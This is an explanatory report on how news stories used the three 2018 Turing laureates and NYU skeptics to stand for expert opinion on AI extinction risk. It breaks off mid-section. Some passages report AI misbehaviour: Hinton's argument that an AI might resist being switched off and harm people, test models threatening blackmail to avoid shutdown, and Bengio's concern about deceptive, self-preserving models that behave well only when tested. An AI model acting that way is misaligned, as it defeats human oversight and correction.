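# How news coverage used divided Turing laureates and New York University skeptics to represent expert opinion on AI risk

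## Who are the scientists, and what is the dispute about?

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun are computer scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, for their work on deep learning, the method behind nearly all current artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2023, Hinton and Bengio have warned that AI could one day wipe out humanity or escape human control. LeCun thinks these fears are unfounded. News organizations covered the disagreement widely, and many of their stories used it to represent scientific opinion in general. Others used professors at New York University (NYU), where LeCun also teaches, to represent the skeptical side. Thousands of other AI researchers have answered survey questions on the same subject, so it is possible to check whether the views of the few people in the stories reflected those of the field.

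### Deep learning and the 2018 Turing Award

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, has given the Turing Award since 1966. The award is named after Alan Turing, the British mathematician who worked out the theoretical limits of computing, and comes with $1 million from Google. People often call it the Nobel Prize of computing. ACM (2019) announced the 2018 award on March 27, 2019, so some articles call it the 2019 award. The award honored the three men for "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" in deep neural networks.

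A neural network is a program built from many simple units, loosely similar to brain cells, with adjustable connections between them. It learns to tell a cat from a dog from labeled examples, not from rules that someone wrote down. A learning algorithm runs the examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the right label, and changes the strength of the connections to reduce the error. "Deep" refers to the many layers of units. In 1986 Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed that one such algorithm, backpropagation, let networks form their own internal representations of data. Backpropagation starts from the error at the output and works backward to find how much each connection contributed.

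LeCun's best-known invention is the convolutional network, which searches for the same small features everywhere in an image. At Bell Labs he trained one to read handwritten digits, and banks later used it in their check-reading machines. According to Smith (2025), in *The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor*, the system at one point processed 10 to 20 percent of all checks in the United States. Bengio's most influential work was on language. A 2000 paper represented each word as a pattern of numbers that captures some of its meaning, and his group later introduced a form of attention, a technique today's chatbots depend on to pick out the relevant parts of a text.

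Most AI researchers long thought neural networks were a dead end. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book about an early kind of neural network, and readers took it to mean that such networks were hopeless. "People thought I was just completely crazy to be working on neural nets," Hinton recalled in *Neural Net Worth*, which Communications of the ACM ran in the month of the Turing Award ceremony. LeCun remembered that Hinton had written one paper in coded language to get around the taboo. Opinion changed in 2012, when Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, almost halved the error rate in ImageNet, a contest in recognizing objects in photographs.

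The three laureates earned their standing by being right when most of their field was wrong. That is a fair reason to listen to them about AI risk, and also a reason not to treat the majority view among researchers as proof of how dangerous AI is. But ACM gave them the prize for inventions, whereas judging whether AI will threaten humanity requires forecasting technology that does not exist yet and guessing how companies and governments will behave. The laureates also disagree with each other about the risk, so their awards can't show who is right.

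### The "godfathers of AI"

The nickname is older than the dispute and at first referred only to Hinton. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and well-known teacher of machine learning, claimed in *Nobel Prizes for AI!* (2024) to have been the first to call Hinton the "Godfather of Deep Learning", which later became "Godfather of AI". Ng added that Hinton had once thanked him for the title, which was good for Hinton's career. The nickname was in use by March 2016, when it appeared in the heading of *Geoffrey Hinton* (2016), a short University of Toronto press release.

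The title "godfather" became plural when the three scientists won the Turing Award. It appeared in the headlines of Bloomberg's *Three ‘Godfathers of Deep Learning’ Selected for Turing Award* and WIRED's *The Godfathers of the AI Boom Win Computing’s Highest Honor*, and Fortune's technology newsletter used it for all three on April 2, 2019. In these stories it was a compliment for technical work that others had built on. A few years later, reporters were using it for the same people in stories about human extinction, to explain why each one's fear, or lack of fear, should count.

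The word "godfather" also makes the group behind neural networks look smaller than it was. ACM had described the laureates as "among a small group" who stayed with neural networks into the early 2000s, so there were others. Ng would like the field to have "numerous godfathers and godmothers".

### From shared worries to a split

When they received the prize, the three did not visibly disagree about extinction in their interviews with Communications of the ACM. Hinton worried about the misuse of autonomous weapons. LeCun worried that governments could use AI to track people and control their behavior, and that companies might ignore bias in their algorithms. Bengio belonged to a group that had just issued the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for developing AI responsibly. All three were discussing machines well short of human intelligence. Bengio said it "might take a very long time"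 to reach human-level AI, and LeCun said the smartest systems had less common sense than a house cat.

Hinton quit Google in early 2023, after the arrival of large language models, the text-predicting systems behind ChatGPT. The University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton wins Nobel Prize in Physics* reports that he "focused on sounding the alarm". But he also said "Nobody really knows what's going to happen" in *The Godfather in Conversation*, a University of Toronto interview from the same year. Bengio also began to warn of extinction in 2023.

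LeCun disagreed with the other two laureates. In a 2023 interview, *Yann LeCun*, TIME reported that he had dismissed existential fears about AI as "preposterous". Three years and several generations of AI systems later, the three were still divided in the same way. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, described LeCun as the only one of them who is not deeply concerned about the risks of AI.

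### Catastrophe, extinction and p(doom)

In the scientists' dispute, "risk" can mean either catastrophic or existential risk. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of a global disaster, whether or not humanity survives. For example, a terrorist group might use an AI system to design a virus that kills fifty million people, leaving several billion to recover. Existential risk is the chance that AI causes human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. This could happen if AI systems ran the economy and the armies, came to pursue goals nobody gave them, and could never be switched off.

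A biosecurity expert could be very worried about the virus and still regard the takeover as science fiction, because the virus requires only a malicious person with a capable tool, whereas the takeover requires machines with aims of their own and the means to defeat everyone who objects. No one can consistently think existential disaster is more likely than catastrophe, since any existential disaster is also a catastrophe. Most of what the laureates worried about in 2019, such as surveillance and biased algorithms, ordinarily counts as neither, however serious it is, so calling AI dangerous does not by itself put someone on either side of the dispute.

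Many people in the debate put a number on their fear and call it p(doom), an informal name for a person's own probability that AI leads to extinction or a comparable disaster. One way to arrive at the number is to multiply two others:

p(doom) = (chance that people build AI powerful enough to cause doom) × (chance of doom if they do)

Someone who thinks such machines have a 50 percent chance of arriving, and a 20 percent chance of causing disaster if they do, has a p(doom) of 10 percent. So does someone who thinks the machines have only a 10 percent chance of arriving but would certainly cause disaster. These two people would probably want different government policies. People who give a p(doom) also tend to leave out the period it covers, which might be ten years or all of the future, and they disagree about whether "doom" includes a world in which humans survive but have no power. A news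 story that reports only the number therefore gives readers little information.

### LeCun's two employers

In 2023 LeCun worked for both NYU and Meta. He had taught at NYU since 2003 and had joined Facebook, as Meta was then called, in December 2013 as founding director of its AI research laboratory, FAIR. Dartmouth's *Yann LeCun*, a biographical page, dates his post as the company's chief AI scientist from 2018 to 2025. The professorship was part time, according to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun*. A reporter could therefore accurately call him either "Meta's chief AI scientist" or "a professor at NYU". The NYU title on its own leaves out his senior position at a company with a large stake in AI, and suggests a scholar with no commercial interest in it.

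"There's no question working at Meta colors my opinion, to some extent," LeCun told TIME, but he maintained that the job also let him see people's real motives. His job is not enough reason to attribute his opinion to his employer, since he held the same view after leaving Meta. The other laureates also had ties to industry. Bengio had co-founded an AI company, and Hinton had spent years at Google before leaving.

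In November 2025 LeCun told colleagues that he planned to leave Meta at the end of the year and start a company, according to an internal memo reported in Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025). The company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, is based in Paris. LeCun is its executive chairman and remains a professor at NYU. By March 2026 it had raised $1.03 billion, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). AMI Labs is developing "world models", systems that learn from video and spatial data how their surroundings behave, and promises that they will plan their actions "subject to safety guardrails". LeCun has long argued that language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence, and the company's prospects depend partly on his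 being right. He therefore still has a commercial interest in the dispute, though a different one from when he worked at Meta.

NYU also had researchers working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, so readers could not tell from an NYU affiliation which side of the dispute a scientist was on.

### Why reporters use a proxy

Reporters have understandable reasons to use quotations from a few scientists as a proxy for the opinion of a whole field. A reporter with a story due in the evening can phone two or three scientists, but not two or three thousand. The subject is also hard to cover. Joshua Rothman, who profiled Hinton for The New Yorker, told Nieman Storyboard, a site about narrative journalism, that nobody could fit all of AI into a single piece but that writing about Hinton "would get you into the ballpark". That seems quite a reasonable approach for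 a long magazine profile. However, a profile of one man does not show how opinion divides among his colleagues, while a news story with a laureate on each side can easily seem to show this.

Prizes make it easier for editors to choose whom to call, because they already know who the Turing laureates are. Prizes also lend weight to laureates' remarks on subjects far from the work that won. In October 2024 Hinton and the physicist John Hopfield won the Nobel Prize in Physics for their research on neural networks (Fortune, 2024). At a press conference on the prize, Hinton said he was proud that a former student, Sutskever, had fired Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who soon returned to the job. The Star's *AI is having its Nobel moment* (2024) called this use of the press conference a "Nobel bully pulpit". Before the Nobel, reporters could set Hinton against LeCun as holders of the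 same award, but afterward only the worried side had a Nobel laureate.

Reporters on AI also had no obvious alternative to quoting individual scientists. A climate reporter can cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, through which hundreds of scientists assess the published research and governments approve the summary. AI researchers had no such body in 2023. ACM represents computer scientists of every kind and had issued no collective judgment on extinction. Anyone who wanted to know what AI researchers as a whole thought had to look for a survey or infer it from the scientists who were available for comment.

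A story that features all three laureates suggests that about two-thirds of AI researchers are alarmed. A story that pairs one worried laureate with one NYU skeptic makes the split look even. In either case, a reader may think that most researchers are either very frightened or not frightened at all, with hardly anyone in between. These impressions are about thousands of people and can be wrong even when every quotation is accurate.

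## How did news stories set the laureates against each other?

Over about a month in the spring of 2023, reporters settled on a formula for stories about AI risk. Two laureates warn of disaster, the third dismisses the warning, and their shared prize makes the disagreement look like a division within the science. Eight stories from that year show how the formula developed and how little readers could learn from them about what other AI researchers thought.

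### Before LeCun became the skeptic

Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, wrote about the warnings on May 3, 2023, and Fortune carried the story. O'Brien first introduced Hinton as the "so-called Godfather of A.I." Hinton had just told a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that machines would learn to manipulate people from "everything Machiavelli ever wrote". O'Brien then introduced Bengio as Hinton's co-winner of "the top computer science prize". Bengio was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton but considered himself more optimistic, and his main fear was that people would use chatbots for disinformation and cyberattacks.

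O'Brien did not quote LeCun in this story and mentioned him only as the third winner of the award, "who works at Facebook parent Meta". Two other people argued against Hinton. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, complained that he was skipping over harm that AI was already doing, such as spreading discrimination and hate speech, "to worry about something farther off". Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere and co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the "T" in ChatGPT, thought talk of extinction was "detached from the reality" of what the models could do. O'Brien disclosed that Hinton had invested in Cohere.

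The critics had plenty of room, with about 110 words of direct quotation from Mitchell and Gomez, compared with about 170 from Hinton and Bengio. O'Brien also said at the start that the worried scientists disagreed about what the dangers were. The story therefore contains at least four distinct opinions, but readers can't tell from it how many researchers held each one.

### The extinction statement

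On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a 22-word statement. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it. The organizers had first shown the text to a few well-known experts, including Hinton. It then reached several big AI companies, where some employees also signed.

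The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named the most prominent signatories, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the writers of the standard AI textbook, and Ilya Sutskever, Hinton's former student. No leader from Meta had signed. The organizers had confirmed every signature by email or personal contact.

The list is good evidence that fear of extinction extended well beyond a few eccentrics. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that there was a misconception "even in the A.I. community" that there were only "a handful of doomers." But the signatures don't show what share of researchers are worried, because nobody knows how many would have refused to sign. The statement also doesn't specify the size of the risk, so people who put the chance of extinction at 1 percent and people who put it at 50 percent could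 both reasonably sign. The broad wording was partly deliberate, since Hendrycks wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the specific dangers and remedies.

Roose listed the company chiefs first, then Hinton and Bengio, "two of the three researchers who won a Turing Award". Two lines later, he noted in parentheses that the third, LeCun, "who leads Meta's A.I. research efforts", had not signed as of that day. Roose did not quote any of the laureates, and attributed the opposing view to unnamed "skeptics" who thought the technology too immature to threaten humanity. A missing signature on the day of release is weak evidence of disagreement, since people miss emails, but LeCun did in fact disagree.

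The BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn*, which appeared at the same time, quoted LeCun's tweet that "the most common reaction by AI researchers" to the prophecies of doom "is face palming". The BBC introduced "Dr Hinton, Prof Bengio and NYU Professor Yann LeCun" as the godfathers of AI, and added in the next sentence that LeCun "also works at Meta". Silicon UK, a technology news site, also used the "NYU Professor" label.

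That tweet is a claim about the whole field, and it came from one party to the dispute. The BBC printed no number that would let readers judge it, although the research group AI Impacts had surveyed AI researchers about extinction the year before. In its own voice, the BBC added that "many other experts" also found the fears unrealistic. It reported "dozens" of signatories, while Roose reported more than 350. Readers of the BBC story could easily have concluded that the signatories were a minority, and readers of Roose's that they were the mainstream, but neither story contained the evidence to show which was right.

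### Two warn and one dismisses

The next day Eleanor Pringle of Fortune wrote a story that quoted only the laureates at any length. She opened by reporting that all three godfathers had turned to warning the industry to slow down, but further down she described LeCun as "far less worried" and said he had "resoundingly rejected calls to delay A.I." Someone who read only the first few paragraphs would have thought the prizewinners unanimous, when the full story showed them split two against one. Pringle also quoted LeCun slightly more than Bengio and almost twice as much as Hinton, taking much of LeCun's material from an article he had co-written four years earlier.

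Pringle took Bengio's words from an interview in the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio feels 'lost' over life's work*. The BBC called Bengio the second of the three godfathers to voice concern and quoted him at length, but gave LeCun one sentence and did not quote him. Bengio disliked the headline, which he called "a statement I never made" in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, a post on his website. The BBC's text does quote him as saying "You could say I feel lost", but by his own account he was only reconsidering whether his research, on its current path, still matched his values.

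By then the word "lost" was already in other stories. It was in Pringle's headline, and two weeks later another Fortune story, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023), quoted only that word from Bengio. Taylor's main subject was LeCun, who at a press event in Paris on June 13 had called the idea that AI gravely threatened humanity "preposterously ridiculous". The story quotes about 90 words from LeCun and three from the other two laureates combined. Taylor described LeCun as Meta's chief AI scientist and, later, as a professor at NYU.

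Taylor's first sentence described "business leaders, technologists, and A.I. experts" as divided over whether AI would bring a renaissance or ruin. The story cited a poll, but its 119 respondents were chief executives at a Yale University summit, including the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola. Forty-two percent of the respondents thought AI had the potential to destroy humanity within five to ten years, and 58 percent thought that could never happen. The evidence of division among AI experts was still the three laureates.

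News outlets repeated LeCun's phrase from Paris as widely as Bengio's "lost". Digital Trends' *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown* set it "in stark contrast" to the views of Hinton and Bengio, and mentioned that Meta had held the event. ABC News used it in July, in a story that the AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023) excerpted. Business Insider's *Threat or not?* used it again in late 2024, after Hinton's Nobel Prize. One BBC interview and one company event thus supplied memorable words for at least seven stories. Readers who saw several of these stories may have taken them as separate evidence that scientists were split, when the reporters were partly repeating the same two remarks.

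### A long profile and a fourth pioneer

Lambert (2023) had more room than a news story allows in *Is AI a danger to humanity or our salvation?*, a profile of Hinton published on June 21 in the British magazine New Statesman. Lambert heard Hinton speak in Cambridge, visited him at home in London, interviewed Bengio, and quoted LeCun mainly from his tweets. The article quotes more than 500 words from Hinton, as is natural in a profile, and fewer than 100 from LeCun.

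Lambert also spoke to three scientists without a Turing Award. Roger Grosse, Hinton's colleague in Toronto, thought no one could dismiss the risks out of hand any longer. Michael Luck, who directed an AI institute at King's College London, was more concerned with bias and ethics. David Barber, head of the AI center at University College London, had heard the arguments about runaway intelligence but did not "get a visceral sense of them". Three people are too few for a survey, but their answers give some idea of the range of opinion among ordinary professors, which the short news stories mostly left out.

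Even so, Lambert wrote that "one major researcher", LeCun, found the fears entirely unfounded. The introduction to the audio version of Lambert's article, *A warning from the godfathers of AI*, said outright that "the three scientists who share the award are divided". Lambert also grouped Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, with LeCun as someone convinced that the models of the day posed no threat. Hassabis had signed the extinction statement three weeks earlier. His position is consistent, because a person can think today's systems are harmless and still fear later ones. But someone with this view is hard to place in a story about two opposing camps, and may appear in whichever camp the quotation suits.

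In the autumn the scientists quarreled in public, mostly on social media. Andrew Ng, a machine learning teacher, had accused big technology companies of "lying" about some AI risks to bring in regulation that would shut out competitors. The technology news site VentureBeat reported the replies, including LeCun's that at least one big company was "not lying about AI existential risk". VentureBeat pointed out that he meant his own employer. He also thought that some technology leaders were sincerely worried but mistaken.

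VentureBeat counted Ng among the pioneers, which made the sides equal, with Hinton and Bengio against Ng and LeCun. It mentioned that Hinton and Bengio had just joined 22 other academics and experts in proposing that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, but it did not name any of the 22. It did include two friendly photographs, one that Ng had posted from a party for Hinton's retirement and one that LeCun had posted of himself with Hinton and Bengio. LeCun's caption said that people can disagree and "still be good friends".

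The table sets out the eight stories in date order. The figures count words inside quotation marks and are approximate.

| Story (2023) | Main people, in order | LeCun's label | Words quoted (Hinton / Bengio / LeCun) | Figure for a wider group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP, in Fortune, May 3 | Hinton, Bengio, Margaret Mitchell, LeCun, Gomez | Meta | 65 / 110 / 0 | None |
| Roose, May 30 | Company chiefs, Hinton, Bengio, LeCun, Hendrycks | Meta | 0 / 0 / 0 | More than 350 signatories |
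| BBC, May 30 | Company chiefs, Hinton, Bengio, LeCun, two critics of present harms, Hendrycks | NYU, then Meta | 0 / 0 / 15 | "Dozens" of signatories |
| BBC, May 31 | Bengio, Hinton, LeCun, Elon Musk, one critic of present harms | Turing Award only | 0 / 195 / 0 | None |
| Fortune, May 31 | Bengio, Hinton, LeCun | Meta | 75 / 135 / 145 | None |
| Taylor, June 15 | Chief executives, Musk, Sam Altman, LeCun, Bengio, Hinton | Meta, then NYU | 2 / 1 / 90 | 119 chief executives |
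| Lambert, June 21 | Hinton, Luck, Grosse, Bengio, LeCun, Barber | Meta | Over 500 / 170 / 75 | None |
| VentureBeat, autumn | Hinton, Ng, LeCun, Bengio | Meta | Own posts / 25 / 110 | 24 authors of a policy proposal |

None of the eight stories gave a figure for AI researchers as a whole. This report includes them because they mention the laureates, so they show only that some widely read publications used the formula, not how common it was. Measuring that would take a systematic count of whom reporters quote across hundreds of stories.

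### How the shared prize shapes the impression

Readers can discount a lobbyist who disagrees with a scientist, but when two winners of the same prize disagree, readers can't dismiss either one as easily and naturally conclude that the experts are split. The "godfather" label strengthens that impression.

The size of the split depends on whom the reporter counts. Of the three winners of the 2018 award, two were alarmed and one was not. VentureBeat added Ng, which made it two against two. Business Insider named all three laureates at the start, but then gave a section each to Hinton and LeCun and ended with "the two Godfathers of AI" holding opposite views, which makes it one against one. The Center for AI Safety counted Turing Award winners from any year and listed three who had signed its statement: Hinton, Bengio and the cryptographer Martin Hellman. None of these ratios can measure the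 balance of opinion among AI researchers, because that balance does not change when a writer adds or drops a famous name.

Half of the eight stories departed from the formula by quoting people whose main concern was the harm AI was already doing. O'Brien quoted Margaret Mitchell, and Lambert quoted Luck. The BBC's story on the statement quoted Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Elizabeth Renieris of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, who feared that automated decisions would become more biased and harder to challenge. Renieris got about 85 words, far more than LeCun. The BBC's Bengio interview included Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face, who wanted society to focus on "very concrete harms" such as predictive policing. ABC News also paired LeCun with such a critic, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute.

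Including these critics improved the stories, because readers could see that a person may reject talk of extinction and still consider AI dangerous. But the reporters often presented them as supporting LeCun. The BBC moved from LeCun to Narayanan and Renieris with the words "many other experts similarly believe". They did roughly agree with him about extinction, but their views of AI in general were very different. LeCun told the BBC in Paris that he expected "a new renaissance for humanity", whereas Renieris expected more inequality and less public trust, so it would be wrong to count them all as "not worried".

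### The Munk Debate

The laureates' disagreement became a live debate on June 22, 2023, when the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, sold out Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. The motion was that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio argued for it with Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT. LeCun argued against it with Melanie Mitchell (not Margaret Mitchell), a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* billed LeCun as "Meta's Yann LeCun", while the notes to the recording, Munk Debates' *Be it Resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat*, put his NYU professorship before his job at Meta.

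Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion and 33 percent opposed it, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, an online forum post. The technology blog Global Nerdy reported that LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, who opposed the motion, won by gaining 4 percentage points in the vote after the debate. The side that gains votes wins a Munk Debate, even if most of the audience still disagrees with it. In this debate, roughly 63 percent would still have been on Bengio and Tegmark's side. A headline would therefore mislead if it reported only that LeCun's side won, or only that most of the audience thought AI was an existential threat.

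Neither vote is strong evidence of what scientists think. The voters had bought tickets to hear about AI risk, and the motion, like the extinction statement, did not specify how likely the threat had to be. The format also required two speakers on each side, whether researchers were evenly split or 95 percent of them agreed.

### Laboratory staff take the lead

By autumn 2026 news stories no longer led with the laureates. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded calm in the press were afraid in private. His post had nearly 160 million views by the evening of September 10, according to *‘Really scary’*,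 a CTV News story (Vennavally-Rao, 2026).

Fortune (2026) noted that AI companies had seen dramatic resignations before, though most of the earlier criticism had been of OpenAI. This time, current Anthropic employees supported the man who had left. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, wrote "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that three Anthropic researchers had gone public.

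On September 9, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* mentioned Coxon first, then Hubinger, then Hinton, and left out Bengio and LeCun. Hinton got one line, which used his estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction to show that Hubinger's number was not unusual. A separate Axios explainer, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, included LeCun in a list of p(doom) estimates and identified him as the founder of AMI Labs. He thought AI doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The entry above his was from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, at 99.99 percent. Axios warned that such numbers are guesses, but a list of famous people's guesses gives readers no way to tell a common opinion from a very rare one.

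Other outlets also presented the laureates as supporting someone else's warning. The headline of Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, for the news site Semafor, fairly summarizes their new role. Opposition could now come from outside science. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reported for The Next Web that the warning had divided scientists, the Pentagon and Washington. When LeCun did get a headline of his own, in Fortune on October 1, Forlini set him against Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom LeCun called "deluded", rather than against Hinton or Bengio. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, reported that Hinton told Channel 4 News in November that he was pleased Anthropic was warning about its own technology.

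Laboratory staff work with the newest systems every day, which gives them a clear advantage over the laureates as sources, but they probably represent the field less well. Anthropic has long presented itself as the company most concerned with safety, and people who already fear AI are presumably more likely to apply for jobs there, so Hubinger's "we" may refer to an unusually worried group. Their employer's interests are also in question, as LeCun's were when he worked at Meta. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a possible value of $2 trillion, and some people took Hubinger's post for marketing, according to Axios.

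The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) made a more specific complaint about the coverage in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He wrote that Coxon could testify to what people at the two companies were thinking, but that some of Coxon's other claims were speculation or outside his expertise, and that the media "too rarely distinguishes" between these kinds of claims. The distinction is sensible and applies to the laureates too.

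Vennavally-Rao turned to Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Ontario, for a doubtful view. Daley did not share the 10 percent estimate, but he did not dismiss Coxon either, saying he would be more alarmed if the warning came from "a plurality of employees". He wanted to know how many people agreed. Neither Vennavally-Rao's story nor the two longer Axios pieces included a figure for Anthropic's staff or for AI researchers in general.

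## What did the three laureates disagree about?

The three laureates disagree about several separate questions, and on some of them they are closer than their best-known quotations suggest. LeCun has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as people, and Hinton admits that nobody knows how to estimate the chance that such machines will kill us. Few readers would guess either fact from news stories in which two laureates warn of disaster and the third dismisses the warning.

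### Why Hinton became alarmed

For most of his career, Hinton assumed that machines smarter than people were a long way off. He once thought the danger was 30 to 50 years away, and later 10 to 20, but by September 2026 he thought it might be ten years away or less, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), a Chinese report on his BBC Newsnight interview.

In talks and interviews after he left Google in 2023, Hinton said he had changed his mind while trying to make computers learn more like brains, because he came to suspect that digital computers already had the better method. People pass knowledge to each other slowly, mostly through language, while thousands of copies of a digital model can each study different material and then share what they have learned by combining the changes to their connections. Hinton thought this helped explain how a chatbot could know far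 more than any one person while having far fewer connections than a human brain.

LeCun told TIME that Hinton changed his mind because he overrated language models, suddenly realized that superintelligence might be near, and assumed that any "more intelligent entity" would want to take over the world. LeCun is right that Hinton thinks more highly of language models than he does, but Hinton's argument does not depend on machines naturally wanting power.

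Hinton's argument depends on subgoals, the smaller aims that someone adopts to reach a larger one. A person who wants to be in Paris tomorrow has the subgoal of getting to the airport. Similarly, an AI system with a long and difficult task might work out that it has to stay switched on, and that the people who could switch it off are in the way. Hinton warned that an AI could form such subgoals even if nobody misused it, and that they might make it "want to get rid of people" (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). He added that the systems' main concern at present is "whatever goal you give them", not human well-being.

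Hinton sees early signs of this in safety tests. He told Australia's ABC Radio that models in these tests had threatened to blackmail people who were going to turn them off (Wood, 2026, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*). Such tests show that a model can behave badly in a situation researchers designed, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use. When the interviewer asked how a superintelligent system could do irreparable harm, Hinton mentioned engineered viruses and attacks on banks and power systems. He thought that listing the methods missed the point, and that people would have to make sure the system never wanted to harm them.

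### Hinton's numbers

Hinton is most often quoted as putting the risk at 10 to 20 percent, but he and the reporters quoting him have used that figure for different outcomes. In late 2024 it was the chance of human extinction within 30 years, according to Madhyamam's *AI could pose an existential threat*. In 2025 TechSpot reported the same range for AI taking control away from humans, which people might survive. Fortune has used it for the chance that AI wipes out humans after someone develops superintelligence.

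These estimates measure different things. The last one applies only if someone develops superintelligence, so the overall chance of extinction by that route is lower. The period an estimate covers matters just as much. If the danger is the same every year, 10 to 20 percent over 30 years is roughly 3.5 to 7 percent per decade.

By that measure, what Hinton told the BBC on September 9, 2026 was more alarming than his 2024 figure. The presenter asked him about the estimate by Anthropic's Evan Hubinger of more than 10 percent within a decade, and Hinton accepted it as reasonable. "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me," he answered, immediately adding that nobody knew how to give a sensible one. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026) quoted him accurately but introduced the quotation by saying he had told the BBC the chance was "over" 10 percent, a stronger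 claim.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that month that Hinton's figure did not come from science or research. 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) reported in Chinese on Hinton's reply, which he gave in an interview with the Guardian. Hinton said he only wanted people to understand that something extremely serious had a real chance of happening, and was not making a forecast. He added that people would not get in a car if they heard it had a 10 percent chance of rolling over.

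Huang was correct about where the number came from, but Hinton had never claimed otherwise. Hinton told ABC Radio that experts were going by instinct, and that the risk was well above 1 percent and well below 99 percent. Whether the true figure is 5 percent or 20 percent hardly matters to someone deciding whether to take the risk, but such a wide range makes Hinton's estimate hard to compare with other people's, because it is compatible with almost every opinion except complete confidence.

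### Bengio's case for caution

Bengio argues that even a small chance of AI destroying humanity is reason to proceed with great caution, so he does not need to know the probability. Taylor Owen, who interviewed him for a podcast, summarized the argument for GZERO Media. Bengio appeals to the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against a very grave harm without waiting for proof that it will happen.

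Some arithmetic shows why the argument is attractive. A 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, about as many as in the Second World War. Governments spend heavily to prevent much smaller disasters. A simple version of the rule is that caution is worthwhile when

cost of caution < (reduction in the chance of disaster) × (harm if disaster happens)

The rule also shows where the argument is vulnerable. A policy's value depends on how far it lowers the chance of disaster, not on how large that chance is to begin with. A pause that half the world's laboratories ignored might lower it very little. Caution can also do harm that is easy to overlook. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview for the journal Dædalus, LeCun recalled that automatic emergency brakes based on his convolutional networks had reduced frontal collisions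 by 40 percent. If regulators had delayed that technology out of caution, more people would have died. Bengio can fairly reply that a defective braking system cannot end civilization, and that he wants caution in proportion to the worst possible outcome.

Bengio is most afraid of agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own. In 2025 he founded a nonprofit research group, LawZero, after concluding that leading models already showed signs of deception and self-preservation. A system that can plan and deceive may behave well during testing because doing so helps it reach its goals, which makes good test results weaker evidence that it is safe. LawZero is trying to develop AI that makes predictions and explains them but has no goals of its own and takes no actions.

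Owen also reported Bengio's complaints that most academic laboratories work on making AI more powerful, not safer, and that company executives, including LeCun, may have commercial reasons to play down the danger. Bengio's tone had not softened by November 24, 2026, when he told CBS News the words quoted in its headline, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026).

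### LeCun's first step: language models are not enough

LeCun reaches his conclusion in stages, and someone could accept one stage and reject the next. He first claims that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. This works well because the number of words is limited, so the model can give each one a probability. The physical world is much harder to predict because nobody can list every possible next frame of a video, and most of the detail in a frame is unpredictable.

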